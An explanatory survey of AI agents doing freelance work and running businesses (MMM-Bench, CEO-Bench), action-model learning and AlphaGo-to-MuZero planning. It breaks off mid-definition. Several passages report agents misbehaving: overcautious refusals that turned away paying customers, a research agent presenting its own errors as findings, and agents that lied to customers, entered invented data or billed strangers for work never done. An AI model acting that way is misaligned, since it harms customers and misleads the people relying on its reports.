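No program can determine exactly whether a client will accept an architectural drawing or an animated logo. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI does such work, using 240 freelance projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the result a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained evaluators compared the AI's result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. They agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

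In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So AI can improve very quickly at work that has no exact checker. But Mazeika and colleagues had to leave out projects that require talking to people, physical labour, or waiting to see the result, such as improving a website's position in search results. In the remaining projects, the brief stays fixed and nobody reacts to the work until the evaluator opens the file. The agent mainly lacks an exact statement of what the client wants, and the human work it learned from probably contains much of that information.

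Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's work, with 11 tasks such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Graders held the results to the standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average in the October 2026 round. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two models and four others also fell short of the employee standard.

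The standard is strict, and Hong and colleagues remove a task from the test once AI can do it. They removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart even after it was shown many examples of Epoch's graphics.

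When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Nothing about this environment was hidden from the agent, and it could have worked out the effect of a low limit without new data, so this failure has more to do with reasoning than with a missing model.

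### Fifteen businesses with real customers

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, went further in December 2026 with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The agents had to think of something to sell and find customers for it. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser, and its agent could start further agents to help. The rules prohibited unsolicited sales messages and required each business to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

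The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The total loss was $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. Because Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news item, Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. So Astra had a view of what customers would do but hardly tested it.

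Fable's best sellers were same-day funeral programmes, which brought in $338, and energy reports that builders need for permits, which brought in $316. Its problem was the cost of finding buyers. All 12 sales in the trial came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, as Faisal reports. Fable's five businesses spent about $1,700 in total. At a rate of 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, cutting the combined loss from $1,013 to about $70, ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers.

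Fable may have misjudged what people would buy and at what price, but a three-day-old website with no reviews would probably sell less than an established one whoever ran it, and few new businesses make a profit that quickly. Each model ran five businesses in a market full of Christmas shoppers, so the ranking could easily be different next time. According to Faisal, Andon Labs concludes that the models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

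### How much a missing model explains

These results don't fit a simple rule that AI does well where it has a model and badly where it doesn't. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index without anyone supplying a model, but it lost money in all five of its businesses. The two tests differ in whether customers react and whether results take time, but also in many other ways.

A simulation makes it easier to find out how much knowledge of the environment matters. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has AI agents run an imaginary software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. An agent uses 34 tools and a company database to set prices, buy advertising, develop the product, negotiate with large customers and read complaints on simulated social media. It can't see how satisfied customers are, how much they would pay or when competitors will improve their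 products. The simulation ends early if the company runs out of cash.

To build this, the three Princeton researchers had to turn an open-ended environment into a closed one. They represent the product by a quality score because they found no reliable way to evaluate an agent's ideas for changing it. They also left out security, legal compliance and fundraising. The competitor is mostly a few equations. When the agent improves its product, one of these equations raises customers' expectations by a random 20% to 50% of the improvement. A real competitor might copy the product, sue, or hire away the engineers.

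Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. Only three models finished with more than $1 million in their best run: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, and four models went bankrupt every time. Early reports ranked a simple rule-based program fourth, but the revised paper ranks it first, with $15.8 million.

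The program sets its prices on the first day and never changes them. It targets a single group of customers, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. Each week it adjusts its computing capacity to recent use, by at most one step. It does no market research and makes no forecasts.

The program had information that the agents lacked, so its win is weak evidence that simple rules beat intelligence. It chose where to advertise from the simulator's table of which channel works best for which group, while the agents had to infer this from sales records. Chen and colleagues also selected its settings from 24 combinations by running each one for the full 500 days, with the same random seed that they used for the agents. This supports the missing-model explanation, because even a crude policy that contains no model can win if people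 who know the dynamics choose it. All of these sums are small next to the $2.2 billion that Chen and colleagues roughly estimate to be possible, so a more flexible strategy could still do far better.

The other measurements support the same conclusion, but more weakly. The agents had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and early in the run, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that went bankrupt every time. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also put more of their advertising money into the best channel than random choice would. We would expect these results if predicting the business well leads to profit, but a more capable model is probably better at forecasting and everything else.

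Some of the differences in results are not due to the environment. Chen and colleagues also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex, two commercial coding-agent programs, instead of their own minimal set-up. Both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less while running the same company. Results varied even more in a simulated office with changing duties. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. None of the 18 had a ready-made model of the office, so the lack of one can't explain why some did so much better than others.

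The short trial probably explains much of the MMM-Bench result. In Fable 5's best CEO-Bench run, the balance had fallen from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30, because the agent was paying for development and advertising that brought in money only later. When Chen and colleagues shortened the task to 50 days and told the agents so, no model finished above its starting balance. They take this as evidence that the models are also weak at short-term goals, but 50 days may be too few for the investment to pay off.

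Agents can make money in a simulated business without a ready-made model of it. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a vending machine business, GPT-6 Astra started with $500 and ended the year with about $15,500 on average. Andon Labs estimates, as quoted by Epoch AI, that a strong human strategy would reach roughly $63,000. The company also runs a real vending machine at Anthropic's office, where the agent lied to customers and bought tungsten cubes in its first month. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the business was doing so well after six months that it had become boring. His report is encouraging, but he has an interest in the result, and part of the improvement may come from newer language models rather than from what the agent learned about its customers.

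The rules in MMM-Bench prevented some ordinary ways of selling, but agents did no better in an experiment with hardly any rules. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. One had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it never did, another had sent mass emails to job seekers, and almost all had chosen to sleep for most of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and budget differed from those in MMM-Bench, but it suggests that the rules were not the main cause of the poor results there.

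Astra's caution explains its lack of sales better than it explains the losses. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times and read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Neon was far less careful. It twice entered invented birth dates on forms and promised customers things it didn't have, yet it lost nearly three times as much per business as Astra.

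In April 2026, Andon Labs put a Google Gemini agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on set-up costs. The agent arranged electricity, permits and staff competently. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent forgot older orders once they dropped out of the text the model can take in at once. The stock is part of the café's state, and an agent that loses track of it can't plan even if it knows exactly what each action does. A hand-built stock list would prevent much of this, without any learning.

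Yang thinks the main obstacle is the time each attempt takes, since a robot can move only as fast as its motors allow, and a single action in machine-learning research may take days. This obstacle is hard to separate from the lack of a model, because a model makes attempts faster. Chen and colleagues could rehearse 24 times because they had the simulator.

The agents in MMM-Bench had to pay for every observation of a customer. Fable's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, at a cost of up to $2.60 each. An experimenter needs roughly 1,100 clicks on each of two web pages to tell reliably that one sells to 4% of its visitors and the other to only 2%. At $2.60 a click, that would cost about $5,700 in total. An agent with $1,000 couldn't afford this comparison, however many hours it had. It would have to start with a good idea of how customers behave, for example from the records of other new shops.

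## Learning planning rules from recorded actions

Records of past actions are often easier to get than a model of the environment. A warehouse logs what its robots do, and a computer card game can log every move. Action model learning uses such records to recover planning operators, which specify the preconditions and effects of each action.

Learning planning rules is easiest from a complete trace, which alternates between states and actions, records every relevant fact in each state, and includes only actions that succeeded. People have already chosen the vocabulary for describing those states and actions, so only the dynamics remain to be learned.

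### Deleting whatever was false

A fact that was false when an action succeeded can't be one of its preconditions, and a fact that changed must be one of its effects. This is enough for a simple algorithm, which Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, analyse:

1. For each action, start with every possible fact as a precondition and with no effects.
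2. Go through the recorded uses of the action and delete every precondition that was false just before one of them.
3. Compare the states before and after each use, and add every difference as an effect.

Suppose the parcel robot records which room it is in, where the parcel is, whether the door is open, whether its gripper is empty and whether the light is on. It has three traces, which all start with the robot in the storeroom:

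- Trace 1: the light is on, the door is closed and the parcel is in the storeroom. The robot opens the door, picks up the parcel, goes through and puts it down in the office.
- Trace 2: the light is on, the door is closed and the parcel is already in the office. The robot opens the door and goes through.
- Trace 3: the light is off, the door is open and the parcel is in the storeroom. The robot picks up the parcel, goes through and puts it down in the office.

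The effects are correct after the first trace. The wrong preconditions disappear more slowly. (The table leaves out "gripper full", which always accompanies "robot holds parcel".)

| Action | Wrong after trace 1 | Wrong after trace 2 | Wrong after trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | parcel in storeroom; light on | light on | light on |
| pick-up | door open; light on | door open; light on | door open |
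| go-through | robot holds parcel; light on | light on | none |
| put-down | door open; light on | door open; light on | door open |

"Light on" remains a precondition of "open" only because the light happened to be on whenever the robot opened the door, and one recording of it opening the door in the dark would remove it. "Door open" is harder to remove as a precondition of "pick up", because the robot has to open a closed door before it picks up the parcel. Removing this wrong precondition would take a recording of a pick-up behind a closed door, which even a thousand more deliveries would not provide.

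### Plans that are guaranteed to work

A model with too many preconditions is still useful, because any plan it permits will work. Stern and Juba prove this by considering preconditions and effects separately. A real precondition was true every time the action succeeded, so the algorithm never deleted it. Whenever all the learned preconditions hold, the real ones therefore hold too. The algorithm can miss an effect only if that fact was already true before every recorded use of the action. The fact is then still among the learned preconditions, so it is already true whenever the model permits the action, and the model predicts the next state correctly.

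Stern and Juba call such a model safe. It suits agents for which a failed attempt is unacceptable, such as their example of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body. The drawback is that the planner rejects some plans that would have worked. If the parcel robot starts at night with the light off and the door closed, the planner finds no plan with the safe model, although it finds one immediately with the four hand-written operators.

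Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, reduce the number of refusals by learning one rule for all doors or all parcels, and by considering only facts about the objects that an action names. "Pick-up" names a parcel and a room but no door, so "door open" is never a candidate. "Light on" remains a candidate because it concerns no particular object. They also prove that, given the same traces, no other model that is certain to be safe permits more plans. The algorithm therefore cannot avoid the remaining refusals with those traces unless it gives up certainty about safety.

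How many traces are enough? Let n be the number of facts that one can state about each action's own objects, added up over all actions. To be sure with probability 1 − δ that the model will refuse at most a share ε of solvable problems, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2n · ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

traces. In a small example with a truck, a package and three actions, n is 6, so 324 traces are enough for 5% refusals with 95% confidence. The reasoning is short. Each fact can be required to be true, required to be false or be irrelevant, and there are also three possibilities for the effects, which makes 3¹², or about 531,000, possible models. A model that is too restrictive for more than 5% of problems has a chance of at most 0.95³²⁴ of fitting all 324 traces. Even multiplied by 531,000, this is less than 5%. In practice, far fewer traces can be enough: in tests on twelve domains from planning competitions,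 the program recovered the real model from at most two.

The bound holds only if future problems resemble the recorded ones. If all the traces come from the day shift, it can't be used to predict how many tasks the robot will refuse at night. Safety doesn't depend on this resemblance, but it does require that actions always have the same effects, that the records are correct and that the vocabulary includes everything that matters. If the records leave out the day of the week, for example, a plan judged safe will fail on Sunday if it uses a door that is locked that day.

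An agent can also keep an optimistic model alongside the cautious one, as *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes. The optimistic model may allow plans that fail, but it always allows at least one plan if the task is possible, so the agent can stop looking if there is none. When only the optimistic model allows a plan, a demonstration of that task would be especially informative. With enough demonstrations, both models converge on the real one.

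### When the records leave out the states

Few logs describe the whole state after every action. *Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT* (Yang, Wu and Jiang, 2007) presents ARMS, a program that can learn planning rules from only the initial state, the goal and the actions in between, although people still supply the predicates. If a recorded plan worked, each precondition was either true at the start or the effect of an earlier action, and nothing in between deleted it. ARMS turns this into many small constraints, weights each partly by how often the actions occur together, and searches for the set of rules that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

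The learned rules are not guaranteed to be correct. Yang and colleagues trained ARMS on 160 plans in each of six domains, then used 40 other plans to measure the share of preconditions that nothing earlier in the plan had made true. The share was zero for a domain about air travel, 5% for one about truck drivers and about 67% for one about planetary rovers, which has 25 predicates. One learned rule lists a crate as at the depot after a hoist has loaded it onto a truck, which is wrong once the truck drives off. Yang and colleagues recommend using the output as a first draft for human editors, and the error rates support limiting it to that use.

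LOCM learns planning rules from recorded actions without being given predicates or states. In *Acquiring planning domain models using LOCM*, Cresswell, McCluskey and West (2013) assume that every object is always in one of a few conditions, and that each action moves it from one particular condition to another. If someone opens a car boot and then fetches a jack from it, opening must leave the boot in the condition that fetching requires. After enough comparisons like this, LOCM is left with two conditions for the boot, which a person would call open and closed.

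Cresswell and colleagues also used LOCM on logs of people playing Freecell, a card game for one player. It learned how cards move, but not which card may go on which, because those relations never change during a game. After someone added three lines declaring these relations, LOCM filled them in from the logs and produced a usable model. It found 88 of the 96 legal ways to stack one card on another in a column. The other eight put an ace on a two, which is legal but never useful, so no player had done it. People who know what they are doing leave some possible actions out of the logs, which is also why the robot's open door remained a precondition. Cresswell and colleagues note that random actions can be more informative, but few warehouses would allow a robot to take them.

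LOCM also makes mistakes that are hard to foresee. In the truck-driver domain, it failed to distinguish a truck with a driver from one without. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) replaced LOCM's rules of thumb with an exact test. The test assumes that an effect always changes something, so an action can't switch on a fact that is already on. Suppose a log shows that the robot picks up parcel 1, goes to the office, puts down parcel 1 and picks it up again. There could be a fact about parcels that only picking up and putting down change, because it would switch on, off and on again. But no fact could be changed by picking up alone, because picking up would have to switch it on twice with nothing switching it off in between.

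Their program, SIFT, applies this test to every possible predicate of this form and keeps those consistent with every log. It then finds the preconditions as the basic algorithm does, by keeping what was true before every use of an action. Gösgens and colleagues proved that a finite set of logs is always enough to recover a model equivalent to the real one, provided the logs also record when two of them pass through the same state.

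Even without that information, the models SIFT learned from five random logs per domain passed every test on other, mostly larger problems in 12 of 14 domains. For example, the model it learned from a sliding puzzle with eight tiles also worked for one with fifteen. The two failures were Grid and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. A player who pushes a box into a corner can't get it out, so random actions soon stop producing anything new to log. When the researchers added an action for pulling boxes, SIFT learned the game correctly.

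Such logs still contain a lot of human knowledge. For the sliding puzzle, each entry has to name the tile, the position it leaves and the position it enters, so the log's designer must already have worked out what a move depends on. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) presents a program that can infer objects missing from the entries, but only if the log records the full states. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, removed much of this restriction. In a delivery domain with one agent, the log entries can be just "move to cell 7", "pick up parcel 2" and "drop", and the new program infers where the agent came from and what it dropped. On average, the logs contained only 55% of the objects that the earlier method required, and the learned models still passed every test. Learning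 can take a lot of computation, as in the truck-driver domain, which took 31 hours on ten processor cores.

### When nobody supplies the vocabulary

SIFT invents predicates, but it learns from robot behaviour that someone has already divided into named actions on named objects. A robot's raw record contains only camera images, positions and joint angles.

In "From Skills to Symbols" (2018), George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez start with a robot that has a set of skills, such as opening a door or going through it. From trials, the robot learns the set of raw states in which each skill can start and the set in which it may end. A sequence of skills is certain to work if each skill can start in every state in which the previous one may end. Konidaris and his co-authors proved that symbols for these sets are necessary and sufficient for deciding whether a sequence will work.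 The symbol "door open", for example, refers to all the states in which the robot can go through the door, whatever its exact angle. The researchers translated the symbols into PDDL, and a real robot learned its own symbols from three-dimensional camera data, map positions and joint angles.

The vocabulary therefore depends on the skills, which a person or a learning system has to supply. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, Konidaris (2015) proposed that an agent alternate between learning skills and building symbols for them, using each set of symbols to learn more abstract skills. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) connected the symbol-building procedure to a robotic system that discovers its own goals and skills. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) covers the opposite case, in which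 people supply symbols such as "hand empty" and the robot learns skills from demonstrations.

Other systems invent predicates from images. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) groups images that show the same state, gives each group a list of yes-or-no facts and trains a neural network to recognise those facts in new images. To plan, it converts an image of the current situation and an image of the goal into lists of facts, then searches for the shortest sequence of actions from one to the other. These facts describe the whole scene rather than individual objects. Gösgens and colleagues criticise an earlier image-based system, LatPlan, for this because a model that doesn't represent objects doesn't carry over to scenes with a different set of objects.

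*Learning First-Order Symbolic Planning Representations That Are Grounded* (Occhipinti, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) describes a program that does learn rules about objects and can then take a new problem as a pair of pictures. But the program needs another system to turn each picture into objects with relations such as "left" and "above". So in these two cases, the learned model either lacks objects or relies on people to say what an object is.

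### Operators written by language models

A language model can write PDDL without any traces because its training text includes a great deal about everyday things such as doors and parcels. Writing the goal is the easiest part, since the vocabulary already exists. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal English. Each model translated more than 92% of them correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The errors came partly from ambiguous wording and partly from goals that the existing vocabulary couldn't express well.

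Full problem files, which also describe the objects and the initial state, were harder for older models. In Planetarium, a benchmark that Max Zuo and colleagues presented in 2025, a planner could solve 94.4% of the files that GPT-4o wrote, but only 24.8% described the right problem. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so current models would probably do better on both tests. The difference between solvable and correct files matters more than the exact scores, because a planner can't detect that a valid file describes the wrong task.

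Newer benchmarks also cover the operators. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a model reads a description of one of 23 domains, with the names of its actions, and writes both files. It succeeds if a simulator with the original rules can carry out the resulting plan and reach the goal. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a benchmark in which a planner checks the files as the number of objects grows. Executing the plan is a better test than checking the syntax, but it can still miss errors. If a model left out the rule that "open" needs an empty gripper, the plan would still work whenever the planner happened to open the door before picking up the parcel. *PDDLCoder* therefore doesn't claim that a successful file is equivalent to the original.

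Language models and traces have different weaknesses, so each could be used to correct the other. A language model would probably treat the light as irrelevant to the door handle, which the three traces couldn't establish. Traces can disprove a precondition the language model wrote, and records of failed attempts can reveal one it left out. Language models can also write models as general programs, which can express more than PDDL operators.

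### Noise, measurements and perception

Juba and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. Elsewhere, a single wrong reading can permanently corrupt the learned model. Suppose a robot's sensor reports an open door as closed 1% of the time. After a hundred trips through the door, there is a 63% chance that at least one record shows the robot passing through a "closed" door. If one does, the algorithm deletes "door open" from the preconditions, and the supposedly safe model permits the robot to drive into a closed door.

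SIFT has a similar problem, because one faulty entry can make it reject a real predicate. Gösgens and colleagues suggest rejecting a predicate only after several contradictions, but they haven't tested this. The change would also give up the certainty that makes safe models attractive. If the door really does stick one time in five, cleaning the data won't help, because an ordinary operator can't represent a probability.

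Continuous quantities cause another failure. Suppose the robot records the door's angle as an exact number and goes through at 74, 81 and 90 degrees. None of these values was true every time, so the algorithm deletes them all, and the learned rule places no condition on the angle. A person could add the predicate "open at least 70 degrees", but would have to know the threshold. The robot could instead accept only angles between 74 and 90 degrees. This is cautious in the same way as a safe model, and works if every angle in that range is wide enough. Effects are harder to learn, since predicting how far a box slides after a push requires an equation rather than a list of facts.

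According to *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (2021), most planning methods assume that a robot can perceive the facts its symbols represent, and systems that need people to label those facts in images work only in simulators or small domains. The paper instead uses actions to supply the labels. If the robot has just opened a door, the image from before shows a closed door and the one from after shows an open door. But training perception this way requires correct operators, which the basic algorithm can learn only if perception is already correct.

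## Learning only what planning needs, from AlphaGo to MuZero

The parcel robot doesn't have to represent "door open" as a fact at all. To plan, it only has to predict which actions will get the parcel delivered. It could do this with latent states, the learned numbers that neural world models use instead of a human vocabulary. MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plans in this way. It followed three earlier programs, and each new one used less human knowledge of the game than the one before:

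| Program | Expert games | Hand-made features | Board symmetry | Rules in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | no | no | yes | yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | no | no | no | yes |
| MuZero (2019) | no | no | no | legal first moves only |

### Removing the expert games

Chess programs had long relied on hand-written rules for judging a position. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book about reinforcement learning and games, nobody found such rules for Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which uses two trained neural networks instead. The policy network gives each possible move a probability. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved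 by playing against itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. AlphaGo uses the exact rules of Go to look ahead. The policy network suggests which moves to examine, and the value network helps judge the resulting positions.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles.

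Go has plenty of recorded expert games, but *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) points out that for other problems human knowledge may be too expensive, unreliable or unavailable. The AlphaGo Zero program started with random moves, and its only input was the stones on the board. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it learned. A single network suggests moves and predicts the winner. A search then runs 1,600 simulated continuations and selects a move that is usually better than the network's first suggestion. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices and its predictions closer to the actual results, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

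After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This score exaggerates the benefit of removing human data, because the researchers had also redesigned the network. In a separate test, two changes to the design each added roughly 600 Elo points. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and network design but also used human games and hand-made features. After a longer training run of 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

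Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human experts. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero outplayed it within 24 hours of training. The lack of human examples did slow some of AlphaGo Zero's progress. It learned ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, though they are among the first things people learn about Go.

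### One program for three games

The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which did without the extra examples and used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The researchers trained a separate network for each game.

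AlphaZero played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It also played 100 games against the shogi program Elmo, winning 90, drawing 2 and losing 8. It examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better than Stockfish at choosing which ones to examine.

AlphaZero also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. But AlphaZero had played 21 million games of Go, more than four times as many, so the result doesn't show that symmetry is useless. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many. AlphaZero needed 34 hours, because it had the exact rules and 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for generating games.

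### How MuZero plans without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules to compute the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all of this with a learned model that consists of three neural networks:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a first latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Go, it receives the last eight board positions. In Atari video games, it receives the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them.
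- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f estimates from a latent state how promising each action is and how much reward will follow: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). Here pᵏ is a policy and vᵏ a value.

Before each action, MuZero computes s⁰ and builds a tree of imagined futures from it. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats three steps, 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari:

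1. Selection. The search moves down the tree from s⁰. In each latent state s it chooses the action a with the highest score

   Q(s, a) + 1.25 · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value found so far for the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability f assigned to the action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor 1.25 grows slightly in large searches.
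2. Expansion. When the search reaches an action it has not tried, g computes the reward and the new latent state, and f computes the policy and value there.
3. Backup. The search adds up the rewards on the path and the discounted value of the new state, and updates Q for every action along the way.

Suppose the robot's search has tried pushing the door eight times (Q = 0.6, P = 0.7) and taking a detour once (Q = 0.5, P = 0.3). The scores are about 0.89 for pushing and 1.06 for the detour, so the search examines the detour next, even though its Q is lower so far. When the search ends, MuZero chooses an action based on how often the search tried each one.

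To train the model, MuZero picks a moment t in a recorded game and computes the latent state from the observations up to then. It applies g five times, using the actions that it actually took but none of the later observations. This is called unrolling the model. At each step it compares the predictions with the record, and training reduces the total error, or loss:

lₜ(θ) = Σ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

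The sum runs over the steps k from 0 to K, where K = 5. Each l measures the difference between a target and a prediction, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The targets are:

- u, the reward that MuZero received.
- π, the share of its attempts that the search gave to each action at that moment.
- z, the value. In board games this is the final result. In Atari it is the reward from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate ν of what follows: zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀.

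MuZero trains all three functions together, so h learns to keep the information g and f need to predict rewards, values and policies. The loss does not require a latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen.

After its first move, the search can include illegal moves, because only the real environment provides a list of legal ones. But illegal moves never occur in the recorded games, so the network quickly learns to give them almost no probability.

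### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, so removing the rules from the search did not weaken its play. Training required a great deal of play, with a million batches of 2,048 positions for each board game while a thousand chips generated new games. The learned model of Go was also good enough for much longer searches than those used in training. In *MuZero*, a DeepMind article, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report that extending the search from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move added over 1,000 Elo points, almost exactly the same gain as for AlphaZero with the exact rules.

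Because MuZero doesn't need to be given the rules, the same algorithm can play Atari games, for which it had no simulator to search in. Researchers score these games so that random play gets 0% and a human tester 100%. MuZero's median score over 57 games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which uses no model. MuZero saw 20 billion frames of each game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze learns more from recorded play by repeating the search on it with the latest network. It reached 731% with 200 million frames, or about five and a half weeks of play, while the best model-free program with that much data reached 431%.

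Planning helped less in Atari than in Go. Searching with more than about 100 simulations did not improve play further, and a trained MuZero did well even when it chose actions directly from its policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari.

In Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored 0, while human testers averaged 4,753. The player has to complete a long sequence of correct actions before scoring. Until an agent finds the first reward, every reward it records is zero, so the model learns almost nothing about the game from predicting rewards and values.

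### Value equivalence

Suppose a lamp above the parcel robot's door switches between red and green at random and affects nothing. A model that predicts camera images has to deal with the lamp because it is visible. A model for planning could simply assume that the lamp is always green. As before, the door opens on 80% of pushes, delivery is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and standing at the door is worth about 9.8, whatever the colour of the lamp. One step of planning with the true dynamics gives pushing the value

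0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (½ × 9.8 + ½ × 9.8) ≈ 9.8

The false model replaces the average in brackets with 9.8, the value for a green lamp, and gets the same result. It is wrong about the lamp half the time, but these errors never change the plan.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Let v be a function that gives each state a value. For a policy π, one step of planning with a model produces a new function:

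T_π v(s) = expected value of r(s, A) + γ · v(S′)

Here A is the action that π chooses in s, and S′ is the next state according to the model. Write T̃ for the same calculation with a second model. The two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

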